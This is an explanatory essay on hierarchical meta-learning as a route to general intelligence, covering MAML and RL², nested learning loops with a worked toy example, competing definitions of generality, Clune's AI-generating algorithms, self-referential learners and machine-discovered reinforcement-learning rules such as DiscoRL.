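# Hierarchical meta-learning as a route to general intelligence

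## What learning at several levels means, and what makes an ability general

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many tasks so that it can learn further tasks faster or better. Engineers train most machine-learning systems for one task, on a large amount of data from that task, and when the task changes they collect new data and train again. People need much less data. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave an example from Atari video games. A leading program of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master one game, while a human player needed two hours. They attributed most of the difference to the program's lack of a good prior, which is what a learner assumes about a task before it sees any data from it.

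Meta-learning is hierarchical when it has several nested learning loops, or when the knowledge a system carries from task to task is itself layered, as when skills are made up of smaller skills. Several schools of research use the term. In both versions, the hope is that a system that has learned how to learn on enough kinds of task could adapt to almost any environment. That would amount to general intelligence, in the sense of doing well on a wide range of tasks, including new ones with little task-specific training. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) notes that researchers have argued for decades that learning to learn should be a critical part of intelligence. Whether the hope is reasonable depends largely on what counts as a level and what counts as general.

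### Tasks and loops

A task is one learning problem, with its own data or environment and its own measure of success. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) defines a task by four things: a loss function, which scores the model's outputs (lower is better); a distribution over first observations; a rule for how each observation and action lead to the next observation; and an episode length. Telling cats from dogs has an episode length of one because each picture is independent of the others. Solving a maze has a long episode because each move affects what the model observes next.

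Training and test tasks come from a task distribution, which is a collection of tasks together with their frequencies. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a picture collection with many kinds of animal but only ten labelled images of each, too few to train an ordinary classifier properly. But telling cats from horses takes much the same skills as telling cats from dogs (finding the animal, looking at the nose and ears, following the outline), so each such problem can serve as one task in a distribution. In their other example, a racing game, the slipperiness of the track varies, and a driver who already knows how to drive only has to find out how slippery the current track is. Tasks that share structure in this way form a task family.

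In meta-learning, an inner loop learns quickly within one task, and an outer loop learns slowly across many tasks to improve how the inner loop learns. The experimenter has to hold back some examples from every task to test the inner loop, and some whole tasks to test the outer loop. The outer loop adjusts the inner loop to reduce its error on the held-back examples of each training task.

As a formula, the two-level objective is

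$$\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_T\big(U(\varphi, D_T)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p(T)$ is the task distribution, $D_T$ is the small amount of data or experience that task $T$ provides, $\varphi$ is the set of parameters that all tasks share, and $U$ is the inner loop, which turns $\varphi$ and $D_T$ into a model for that task. $\mathcal{L}_T$ is that model's loss on fresh data. The objective is to find the shared parameters that give the lowest expected loss after adaptation. Ordinary training on a mixture of tasks leaves out $U$ and minimises the loss of $\varphi$ itself, which can lead to a very different choice of $\varphi$.

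*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model's initial parameters, the learning rate and other settings of the learning algorithm as shared parameters that the outer loop typically learns. Meta-learning is called meta-reinforcement learning when every task is an environment that gives rewards. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides a system's parameters into meta-parameters, which only the outer loop changes, and task parameters, which the inner loop sets anew for each task.

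### Two ways to build the inner loop

The 2017 method of Finn and colleagues, MAML for short, keeps the inner loop that neural networks already use, gradient descent, and has the outer loop choose where it starts. Gradient descent moves a model's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Training begins with a batch of tasks. For each task, the algorithm starts from the shared parameters $\theta$, takes a few examples and makes a step of size $\alpha$:

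$$\theta'_T = \theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_T(\theta).$$

It then computes the loss of $\theta'_T$ on new examples from the same task, adds these losses up over the batch, and moves the starting point so as to lower the sum:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_T \mathcal{L}_T(\theta'_T).$$

The algorithm then discards the adapted parameters and draws another batch. The outer update differentiates through the inner step, so it takes a gradient of a gradient, which requires extra computation. Finn and colleagues also tried a version that reduces this computation by dropping the second derivatives. The resulting starting point need not perform well on any task, as long as one or two steps from it improve performance a lot.

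In RL², by Duan and colleagues, the inner loop runs in the memory of a recurrent network, a set of internal numbers carried from each step to the next. At every step the network receives the latest observation, its own last action, the reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its memory persists across episodes in the same environment and starts blank in a new one. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all episodes in an environment, rather than over a single episode, which can make exploration worthwhile. In the paper's mazes, the best policy is to search for the target during the first episode and then, with the maze unchanged, go straight to it. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and all further learning happens in the memory. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples or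 experience in its input without changing its weights.

In these tests, the inner loop matched or beat hand-designed methods on short tasks but fell behind the best of them on longer ones. One test was the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown odds and a fixed number of pulls. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, the trained network averaged 6.7 wins, compared with 5.0 for random pulls and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a hand-designed method with an optimality guarantee for a closely related version of the problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9 wins and the Gittins index 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index did. The network's memory could therefore hold the better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it. In small random environments with ten states and five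 actions, the network beat every hand-designed method over 10 episodes (156.2 against 150.2 for the best of them) but trailed the best one over 100 episodes (1,913.7 against 1,973.9).

In MAML, people supply the learning rule, and an adapted model can keep taking gradient steps like any other network. In RL², the outer loop also shapes the learning rule, including how the learner explores, so training has more to discover and can go wrong in more ways. In both designs, the task distribution becomes the learner's prior, so whoever picks the training tasks also determines, perhaps unintentionally, the assumptions built into the learner.

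### Two senses of hierarchy

With two loops in place it is natural to add a third. Something has to choose the inner step size $\alpha$, for instance, and that choice could also come from learning. Call such higher settings $\psi$. *Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning* (2019) writes meta-training as one minimisation inside another, each with its own clock, and the same pattern extends upwards:

$$\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim q(T)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_T\big(U_\psi(\varphi^*(\psi), D_T)\big)\Big], \qquad \varphi^*(\psi) = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_T\big(U_\psi(\varphi, D_T)\big)\Big].$$

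The inner loop fits a task, the middle loop finds the best shared parameters for a given $\psi$, and the top loop searches over $\psi$. Nested levels are three or more loops, each shaping the faster one inside it. But if $p$ and $q$ are the same distribution, the top and middle loops minimise the same quantity, and one search over $\varphi$ and $\psi$ together would reach the same minimum. A third level is a separate kind of learning only when its objective depends on something the second level's does not, such as a wider range of task families or a longer stretch of time.

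The number of levels also depends on where one starts counting. MAML's outer loop sits one level above ordinary training, since it learns from whole datasets where ordinary training learns from single examples. The 2024 test-time-training paper, *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, instead puts the extra loop one level below ordinary training. A small model inside the network trains on the sequence that the network is reading, while the outer loop is plain supervised learning. The outer loop therefore needs no collection of tasks, which makes it easier to scale. The small model could itself contain another inner loop, adding a further level below.

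A skill hierarchy is a layered policy in which a high level chooses among reusable low-level skills. For example, a robot might open doors by combining skills for reaching, gripping and pulling. Such a robot need not learn to learn, because an engineer could write every skill by hand. Conversely, MAML has two learning loops but can run on a flat network. People confuse skill hierarchies with nested learning loops partly because one system can have both. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a design in which the inner loop trains the skills and the policy that picks among them, while the outer loop learns what each skill should aim for and when it should stop. In another design, the outer loop learns the skills, and only the high-level policy has to adapt to each new task.

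The phrase's third use is as the name of a method in Zou and Feng's *Hierarchical Meta Learning* (2019). The method trains a model to transfer what it learns between tasks whose outputs differ in structure.

### An example with two tasks

Two tasks simple enough to solve by hand show what each added loop contributes. The model is a single number $\theta$, and each task has the loss $\tfrac12 c(\theta - a)^2$. The best value of $\theta$ is $a$, and $c$ sets how steeply the loss rises away from it. The first task has $c = 1$ and $a = 0$, and the second has $c = 3$ and $a = 10$.

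Ordinary joint training minimises the mean loss of $\theta$ itself. The minimum is at the $c$-weighted average of the two right answers, which is $(1 \cdot 0 + 3 \cdot 10)/4 = 7.5$.

Now suppose the learner takes one gradient step of size $\alpha = 0.25$ on whichever task it is given. The step multiplies the distance from the right answer by $1 - \alpha c$, which is 0.75 on the shallow task and 0.25 on the steep one. The loss after the step is therefore $\tfrac12 c(1-\alpha c)^2(\theta - a)^2$, and the best starting point is the average of the two right answers with weights $c(1-\alpha c)^2$. These weights are 0.5625 for the shallow task and 0.1875 for the steep one, a ratio of 3 to 1, whereas joint training weights them 1 to 3. The starting point therefore moves to 2.5. Its mean loss is higher than that of the joint-training starting point before the step (43.75 against 18.75) but lower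 after it (about 3.5 against 8.2).

This is because one step nearly solves the steep task from anywhere nearby, so it is better to start close to the shallow task, where gradient descent is slow. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) derived these weights for linear regression, with an extra term for noisy data, in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* They call the slow tasks hard, and proved that in their setting MAML gains substantially over joint training only if the tasks differ in hardness and the hard tasks have solutions close to one another and far from those of the easy tasks. In one of their simulated environments, where hard tasks were a fifth as steep as easy ones, joint training had about three times MAML's excess loss after adaptation. If both toy tasks had the same $c$, both methods would give a starting point of 5, and the second loop would have no benefit.

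Joint training does worse on some other task families. *Online Meta-Learning* (Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a set of different sine waves, where a single model fitted to all the data at once predicts the flat line $y = 0$. A learner that treats each wave as a separate task can identify the wave from a few points.

The third, top loop tunes the step size $\alpha$. MAML, by Finn and colleagues, allows the step size to be fixed or learned. For each $\alpha$, the middle loop finds the best $\theta$, and the top loop looks for the $\alpha$ that leaves the least loss. The loss can reach zero at $\alpha = 1/3$, because a single step then solves the steep task from any starting point, so $\theta$ can be set to 0, where the shallow task needs no step. This value of $\alpha$ also matches Collins and colleagues' rule of thumb, which sets the step size to one over the steepest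 task's curvature.

The trouble starts with a task unlike these two. Take $c = 7$ and $a = 10$.

| Learner | Start $\theta$ | Step size | Mean loss on the two training tasks, after one step | New task, before the step | New task, after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 7.5 | 0.25 | 8.2 | 22 | 12 |
| Two levels | 2.5 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 197 | 111 |
| Three levels | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 350 | 622 |

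The tuned learner gets worse when it adapts to the new task. A gradient step brings $\theta$ closer to the answer only if $\alpha c$ is below 2. The tuned learner's step of 1/3 meets this condition for $c$ below 6, and the two-level learner's step of 0.25 meets it for $c$ below 8. On the new task, the tuned learner overshoots so far that each step increases its distance from the answer by a third, while each step of the two-level learner reduces the distance by a quarter. By fitting the step size exactly to the training tasks, the top loop narrowed the range of $c$ over which adaptation helps, and no training task had a $c$ large enough to reveal this.

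This example doesn't show that two levels are safer than three. At $c = 9$ both learners would diverge, and joint training has the lowest loss on the new task only because 7.5 is near 10. The three-level learner also has a second perfect solution, $\alpha = 1$ with $\theta = 10$, which would have started exactly at the new task's answer. On an equally steep task with a different answer, that solution would have multiplied its error by six at every step. The two training tasks give no reason to prefer either perfect solution, so which one training finds depends on accidents such as where the search began. Perfect performance on new tasks from the training distribution is therefore little evidence of how a learner will perform on tasks outside it, and Hoppmann and Scholz distinguish between the two.

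### Three definitions of generality

The AI researcher Richard Ngo treats generality as a spectrum, based on how far a learner can succeed outside its training. At one end is the task-based approach, where a system does well at each task because people optimised it for that task. Ngo compares this to electricity, a powerful and general technology whose applications people still have to design one by one. At the other end is the generalisation-based approach, where a system can understand new tasks with little or no task-specific training because it generalises from earlier experience. Many cases fall between the two because the borders between tasks are partly arbitrary. For example, the game program AlphaZero trained by playing itself and then faced human opponents, who play differently, which could count as one task or two. Ngo also argues that jobs with little training data will need generalisation,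 but this is a prediction about AI development rather than part of the definition. By this standard, an outer loop should be judged by how much the new tasks its learner can handle differ from its training tasks.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a single number. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and formally as

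$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The sum runs over every computable environment $\mu$ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits cut it about a thousandfold. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this scale because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and the machine can do nothing in the others. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher.

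The formula closely resembles the outer-loop objective of RL², which is also expected reward averaged over a distribution of environments. Legg and Hutter in effect fix the distribution, giving simple environments the most weight. They identify a theoretical agent, AIXI, that would maximise the score, but nobody can build it because $K$ is not computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses the problem of turning the definition into a practical test.

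The simplicity weighting is the contested part of the definition. Legg and Hutter defend it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because program length depends on the choice of a reference computer. Legg and Hutter concede that a different choice can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expect the effect to be small for very capable agents. They also deliberately leave out how much computation an agent uses. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Speed of learning does count, since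 an agent that learns slowly can lose reward in the meantime.

François Chollet rejects the idea that a score for performance measures intelligence at all. Unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can buy any level of skill at a task that the developers know in advance. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. With the symbols slightly changed, the formula is

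$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\, w_T\, s_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{G_{T,C}}{B_T + E_{T,C}} \right].$$

The average runs over the tasks in a chosen scope. For each task, $s_T$ is the level of skill that counts as a solution, and $w_T$ is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. In the fraction, $B_T$ is the system's built-in knowledge, measured as the share of the task's shortest solution that it contains before training, and $E_{T,C}$ is the relevant new information it receives during training. $G_{T,C}$, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that remains to be found even given the system's initial state and the simplest program that would have handled the training situations perfectly. Two systems that reach the same skill can therefore get very different scores,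 with the higher score going to the one that had less built-in knowledge and new information to draw on.

Chollet also defines intelligence relative to a scope of tasks, and rejects a single absolute scale like Legg and Hutter's. Even human intelligence is limited to certain tasks: people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules at finding the longest route. He therefore thinks a test should cover the range of tasks that matter to humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, identifies a risk in how this approach tests intelligence. Chollet's ARC benchmarks consist of abstract puzzles, so a definition that relies on them may end up measuring talent for that sort of puzzle. Definitions based on performance run the opposite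 risk of being so loose that existing systems trivially meet them.

Chollet counts assumptions about how to learn as part of intelligence, but holds that a fair test must control for built-in knowledge about objects and the world. He grants that the boundary between the two is partly subjective. Meta-learning makes this boundary harder to draw, because an outer loop writes both into the same parameters. In the toy example, the learner with $\alpha = 1$ and $\theta = 10$ has the answer to the steep task stored in its starting point and would overshoot from anywhere else, so it deserves no credit for learning that task. The learner with $\alpha = 1/3$ has a step size that solves the same task from any starting point. That looks more like a way of learning, although it also encodes the task's steepness. In a network with billions of parameters, nobody can separate the two by inspection.

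A single system can rate differently under the three definitions. Imagine an office program trained on records of nearly every kind of clerical work. It can immediately do a job well that did not exist last month, such as reconciling shipping accounts in a new format, so it sits well towards the generalisation-based end of Ngo's spectrum. Now suppose it has two buttons and gets a reward each time it presses a different button from the last one, but it never learns to alternate. Describing this game takes a much shorter program than describing a shipping office, so the game counts for more in Legg and Hutter's measure. If the office program fails at simple games in general, its score on that measure is low.

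Its makers could sharply raise that score, the sum $\Upsilon$, by adding thousands of small hand-written programs, one for each simple game. The system's place on Ngo's spectrum would hardly change, because every addition is task-based. The additions would count for almost nothing on Chollet's measure, since the solutions were there before any learning began. The shipping job might count for little too, if the training records already contained most of what it required. A rival that started with a thousandth of those records and needed a morning's practice could score higher on Chollet's measure, while the program that needed no practice would still rank higher on Ngo's spectrum.

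## The case for learning every level instead of designing it

MAML and RL² each learn one part of a learner, but people still design the network, the outer loop and the training tasks. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) argues that machines should learn nearly all of this too. He calls an algorithm that does so an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA. He is highly uncertain, but thinks this route will probably be the first to reach general AI, which he defines roughly as AI at least as smart as a human.

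### Clune's argument

Most researchers follow what Clune calls the manual path. They discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time (better memory, better exploration, ways to avoid forgetting), and somebody must later combine them into one machine. He lists dozens of known blocks and suspects that many are still missing. Combining them also looks daunting, because a block that works well with some others may fail with the rest, and a machine made of a hundred opaque parts would be very hard to debug. The successful combinations he cites had around six to thirteen parts. A full one might take a large team years of work, on the scale of the Apollo programme, while scientists mostly advance their careers by working in small teams that publish a few papers a year.

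His alternative starts from the premise that, historically, learned components tend to replace hand-designed ones given enough data and computing power. Computer vision is his clearest example. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand, with little success. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and used a learning algorithm to determine how to use them. From about 2012, neural networks that also learned the detectors performed better. Speech recognition and translation followed the same pattern.

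The next premise extends the trend from solutions to the methods that find them, but the evidence for this was thinner. Clune pointed to programs that search for network architectures, which had set records on two well-known image benchmarks, and to early work on learned learning rules. But the vision networks of 2012 learned their detectors using an architecture and a learning rule that people had designed, so they support the weaker claim that learning can fill in a human design. Human researchers also designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, rather than finding it through an automated search.

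If the trend does extend to the machinery, an AI-GA has to learn three things, which Clune calls pillars: the architecture, the learning algorithm, and the environments in which the learner trains. A researcher who lets an outer loop find the learning algorithm has to design a task distribution for that loop instead, and Clune sees no reason to keep doing this by hand. He considers learning the environments the hardest and least-studied of the three pillars.

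The last step of the argument concerns speed. An AI-GA can use as much computing power as it is given, and computing power keeps growing. Small teams can start work on one immediately, without waiting for a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. Clune also guesses that an AI-GA needs fewer human-designed parts than the manual path, though it still needs some, such as its types of artificial neuron. He concedes that the manual path uses computing power more efficiently and will probably produce the more useful systems in the near and middle term. He writes that his confidence would rise greatly if vastly more computing power were available tomorrow. A reader could therefore accept all his arguments about learned components and still expect the manual path to reach general intelligence first.

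An AI-GA would also need an enormous amount of experience, which seems the opposite of intelligence as Chollet defines it. Clune answers that an inefficient outer loop is acceptable if the learner it produces needs only a few examples of a new problem, such as a new disease. Under Chollet's formula, any knowledge of diseases that the outer loop had built in would still lower that learner's score, but a better way of learning would raise it.

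### Evolution as an existence proof

Clune is also optimistic because Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm, started with simple replicators and eventually produced the human mind. He therefore calls learning as much as possible "the only approach that we are certain can work".

*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) describes how learning is nested in animals. Over many generations, evolution captures what rarely changes, such as intuitive physics and basic movements. Within its lifetime, an animal learns the general structure of its tasks, such as how to find the way around cities in the case of a person. The fastest learning deals with a single case, such as finding one restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Each slower process supplies the prior for the faster one inside it. These levels are nested in the strict sense because each has its own timescale and range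 of tasks.

Development connects evolution to what an animal learns in its lifetime. Children form increasingly complex theories about the world in a fairly predictable order. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has proposed that they build on core knowledge of things such as objects and agency, present from very early in life. Animals can also inherit a readiness to learn something, such as a map of their surroundings. Place cells are neurons that tend to fire when an animal is in one particular spot. The tendency to form them is innate, but the animal has to learn a new map in each environment.

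One of the first experiments on learning to learn, which Wang recounts, showed the two faster levels in monkeys. Every six trials, the experimenters presented two new objects, only one of which earned a reward, regardless of its position. An animal that understands the task guesses on the first trial and then knows the answer for the other five. The monkeys learned slowly, over a long period and many sets of objects, to work out each new answer from a single trial.

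Evolution can favour learning through the Baldwin effect, even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Animals that learn a useful behaviour quickly leave more offspring, so genes that help with learning spread. Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated this in a simulation that Wang finds compelling.

A similar calculation shows how learning lets natural selection favor animals whose genes are only partly right. Suppose an animal benefits only if 20 connections in its brain are all set correctly, each to one of two values. If genes fix all 20 at random, about one animal in a million gets the benefit. An animal with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none, so selection doesn't favor getting closer. Now suppose genes fix ten of the settings and leave the other ten to trial and error. About one animal in a thousand has all ten inborn settings right, and it finds the rest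 after about a thousand random tries. A relative born with eleven correct settings and nine left to learn needs only about 500 tries, so it enjoys the benefit for longer and leaves more offspring.

MAML's outer loop works on the same principle, since it scores a starting point by how well the model performs after learning. Wang notes that other researchers have connected the two.

The human brain is therefore good evidence that a slow, simple search can produce a general learner without anyone designing the levels, but much weaker evidence that such a search is the quickest route. Clune says evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation" and grants that nobody knows all the ingredients that made it work or how best to imitate them. He predicts that imitating only the essentials will reduce the computation by orders of magnitude, but nothing in the biology supports that estimate. The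 brain is also a single success, and we would observe a success even if the process nearly always failed, because creatures that can wonder about their origins exist only where it worked. Nor does the presence of nested levels in nature show that intelligence requires them. Some critics doubt that evolution resembles an outer loop closely enough to support the argument at all.

Biology is also of limited help to AI engineers. Wang observes that neuroscientists study priors that animals already have, while AI researchers usually start from a network with random weights and need a source of priors.

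### Learners that change their own learning rule

In an AI-GA, people still have to design the outermost algorithm. Another loop above it could improve that algorithm, but people would then have to design that loop. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2026) reviews his attempts to escape this regress. His 1987 diploma thesis applied genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, to itself, so that programs evolved better ways of evolving programs, with further levels above. From 1992 he built neural networks that could inspect and run their own procedures for changing weights. In 1994 he proposed policies that modify themselves during a single life with no resets. His 2003 Gödel machine was designed to change its own code only when it could prove that the change was beneficial.

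Schmidhuber distinguishes true meta-learning from transfer. A network trained on one collection of pictures will usually learn a second collection faster, but he counts this as transfer because the network's learning algorithm hasn't changed. He also doesn't count adjusting a few settings of a learning algorithm as true meta-learning. He requires the learning algorithm to be a program in a language that can express any computation, with instructions that let the program rewrite itself in any computable way. MAML doesn't meet this standard because it only finds a good starting point for gradient descent. The toy learner whose top loop tuned its step size doesn't meet it either. RL² is harder to classify because its outer loop is fixed, but its inner learning rule is whatever the network's memory computes.

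A system could satisfy Schmidhuber's definition and still learn badly. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, a thesis that Schmidhuber supervised, draws a distinction that is easier to test, based on how widely the learning works. Most meta-learners are few-shot learners, which learn quickly on tasks similar to their training tasks. A general-purpose meta-learner would instead discover a learning algorithm that people could reuse on very different problems, as they reuse gradient descent.

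In an ordinary network, an outside algorithm sets the weights, and the network controls only its own temporary activity. A self-referential network controls both. Kirsch built one from layers that each have a single weight matrix $W$. Given an input $x$, the layer computes

$$(y, k, q, \beta) = W\,\psi(x),$$

where $y$ is the layer's output and $\psi$ squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The other three results, $k$, $q$ and $\beta$, are instructions for changing $W$:

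$$W \leftarrow W + \sigma(\beta)\,\big[\psi(W\psi(q)) - \psi(W\psi(k))\big] \otimes \psi(k).$$

The layer generates two patterns, $q$ and $k$, compares its responses to them, and changes $W$ so that the response to $k$ moves towards the response to $q$. The factor $\sigma(\beta)$, always between 0 and 1, sets how far it moves. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in another, so two lists of 100 numbers specify 10,000 changes. A network needs some compact method like this because it has far more weights than active units to control them.

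One part of $W$ produces the output $y$, and the other parts produce $k$, $q$ and $\beta$, which are the instructions for updating $W$. When an update changes the part that produces $y$, the network behaves differently, which is ordinary learning. An update can also change the parts that produce the instructions, and then the network learns differently from then on. The new instructions can rewrite those same parts again, so the network can also change how it changes its learning, and so on without limit. Nobody has to choose the number of levels, because the same equation updates all of them.

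However, the equation doesn't ensure that the changes are improvements. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber handled this with the success-story algorithm, which saves checkpoints and undoes self-modifications when average reward falls. Kirsch keeps a pool of networks, gives more running time to those that earn more reward, and adds their self-modified versions to the pool.

Kirsch tried this on small problems. The first had two slot machines, one that always paid and one that never did. A network with random initial weights learned to choose the paying machine every time after about 40 rounds. Random mutation with the same selection did equally well. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than random mutation, which suggests that selection had also favoured networks better at modifying themselves, but the best policy kept the pole up for only about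 100 steps. In a third test, the good and bad slot machines swapped places at random times, and the networks learned to follow the swaps if they received the reward as an input. The system converged to a fixed solution instead of improving indefinitely, which Kirsch expected in such simple environments.

Self-reference thus removes the fixed number of levels but still relies on a fixed evaluation from outside the system, and Kirsch leaves open whether his selection scheme is itself a simple outer loop. He also argues that self-reference adds no expressive power, because a large enough network that learns in its memory, as RL² does, can imitate any self-referential network, and vice versa. So two designed loops could produce a system with any number of levels in its memory. Training may not find such a system, however, and the same question arose with RL² and the Gittins index.

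The company GoodAI organised its research around learning of this kind. Its roadmap for 2022 (GoodAI, 2021) describes a planned agent called Badger, made of many modules that share one policy but have different internal states. An outer loop would discover the shared policy. The inner loop would then run for longer and longer, until the agent could learn indefinitely and invent its own goals. GoodAI also funded related work by outside researchers and pursued a "manual" Badger with no outer loop, in which people design much of the modules' behaviour. The company judged that none of the many attempts to build an adaptive, self-improving learning algorithm had yet surpassed hand-engineered methods in quality and generality.

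### Learning rules that machines discovered

Reinforcement learning has since become the best place to test whether learned learning algorithms can replace designed ones. People developed its standard algorithms over decades, and most rely on a few shared ideas, such as a value function, which predicts future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, from 2020, describes an outer loop that learns an entire update rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the prediction. The outer loop learned the rule on simple tasks such as grid worlds, and agents could also use the rule to learn Atari games.

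Its best-known successor is Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues described in *disco rl* (2025) and also published in *Nature*. A large population of agents trains in parallel, each in its own environment. Besides choosing actions, each agent makes predictions that have no preassigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's predictions and rewards and produces targets for both its predictions and its action probabilities. The agent then moves closer to those targets by gradient descent on its weights. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its early targets are useless. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform after updating toward the targets, differentiates back through those updates, and adjusts the meta-network to improve that performance. When discovery ends, the meta-network's weights stay fixed and it can train new agents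 from scratch.

DiscoRL has two loops, in the sense used in the previous section. It learns the rule that sets the targets, but people designed the outer loop, the network architectures, the games and the gradient descent inside each agent.

The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues used the fixed rule to train agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on the 3D tasks of DMLab-30. Disco103 added those two collections to the games used for discovery. They also tested both rules on domains not used to discover either one (the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban). Across these benchmarks, they report that DiscoRL outperformed or was competitive with the best existing algorithms. It also worked for agents with far more parameters than those used in discovery, and it improved as they added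 more, and more varied, environments to discovery. The unlabelled predictions carried information about upcoming events, such as large rewards. These results support Clune's first premise for his second pillar, because a machine found a rule that can compete with decades of human design and is useful beyond the games that produced it.

Later tests were less favourable. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015, on six tasks. It also repeated DiscoRL's discovery procedure on a small budget, using sixteen randomly generated games instead of human-made ones, and produced a new rule, also called GREMLIN. The table gives mean scores over five agents after 4 million steps (higher is better).

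| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 lost to DQN on four of six tasks, and its lead on Seaquest was smaller than the variation between agents. On Breakout, one of the Atari games from which it was discovered, it barely beat an untrained rule. But the conditions were quite different from those of its discovery. DiscoRL's agents had learned from images over lifetimes of 20 million to 200 million steps, while Gaspard's were small networks that read the game's 128 bytes of memory and had 4 million steps. Gaspard also points out that an unsuitable learning rate can hold back a useful rule. The comparison suggests that the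 rule's advantage depends on what the agents observe and how they are trained, which is a limitation in a rule meant to replace general-purpose algorithms, but it doesn't contradict the results of Oh and colleagues.

The GREMLIN rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games that Gaspard tested, including the six in the table, but trailed DQN on most of them. It was also unreliable. On Space Invaders, three of its agents came close to DQN's average, while two did worse than agents with the untrained rule. However, its discovery used only about 225 million steps of agent experience, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57, and Gaspard made only one discovery run, so it is impossible to tell whether more training would have let the rule catch up.

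Training alongside a partner that is also learning is another change of conditions, since DiscoRL's discovery involved only single agents. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 in this setting and compared it with MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for teams. In a short navigation task, the Disco103 team's score rose by 1.07. When the trained agent was paired with its partner's original, untrained version, however, the score was 0.12 lower than before training, so the agent had not learned a skill that worked with its old partner. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, both with its own partner and with unfamiliar ones.

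In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, while Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. Luo and Li attribute the difference to rigid routines that MAPPO's agents had learned, which suited one partner but led to collisions with others. In a simulated flocking task, though, Disco103 did much worse when the partner learned from separate experience instead of from their shared flights. The discovered rule had some advantages in a setting that its discovery never covered, but they varied with the task and with how the partner learned.

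A learned rule can be computer code instead of a neural network. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had language models write update rules as code. The models made each new rule by rewriting one part of an existing rule or combining two. Over ten generations, the researchers scored every rule by training agents with it five times on each of five control tasks, and kept the better ones. They banned several standard mechanisms during the search, including the usual way of updating value predictions, to force the models away from textbook algorithms. After further tuning, the best rules were competitive with established algorithms, including DQN. However, the researchers scored each training run by its best result at any point, so a rule could rank highly even if its agents later got worse.

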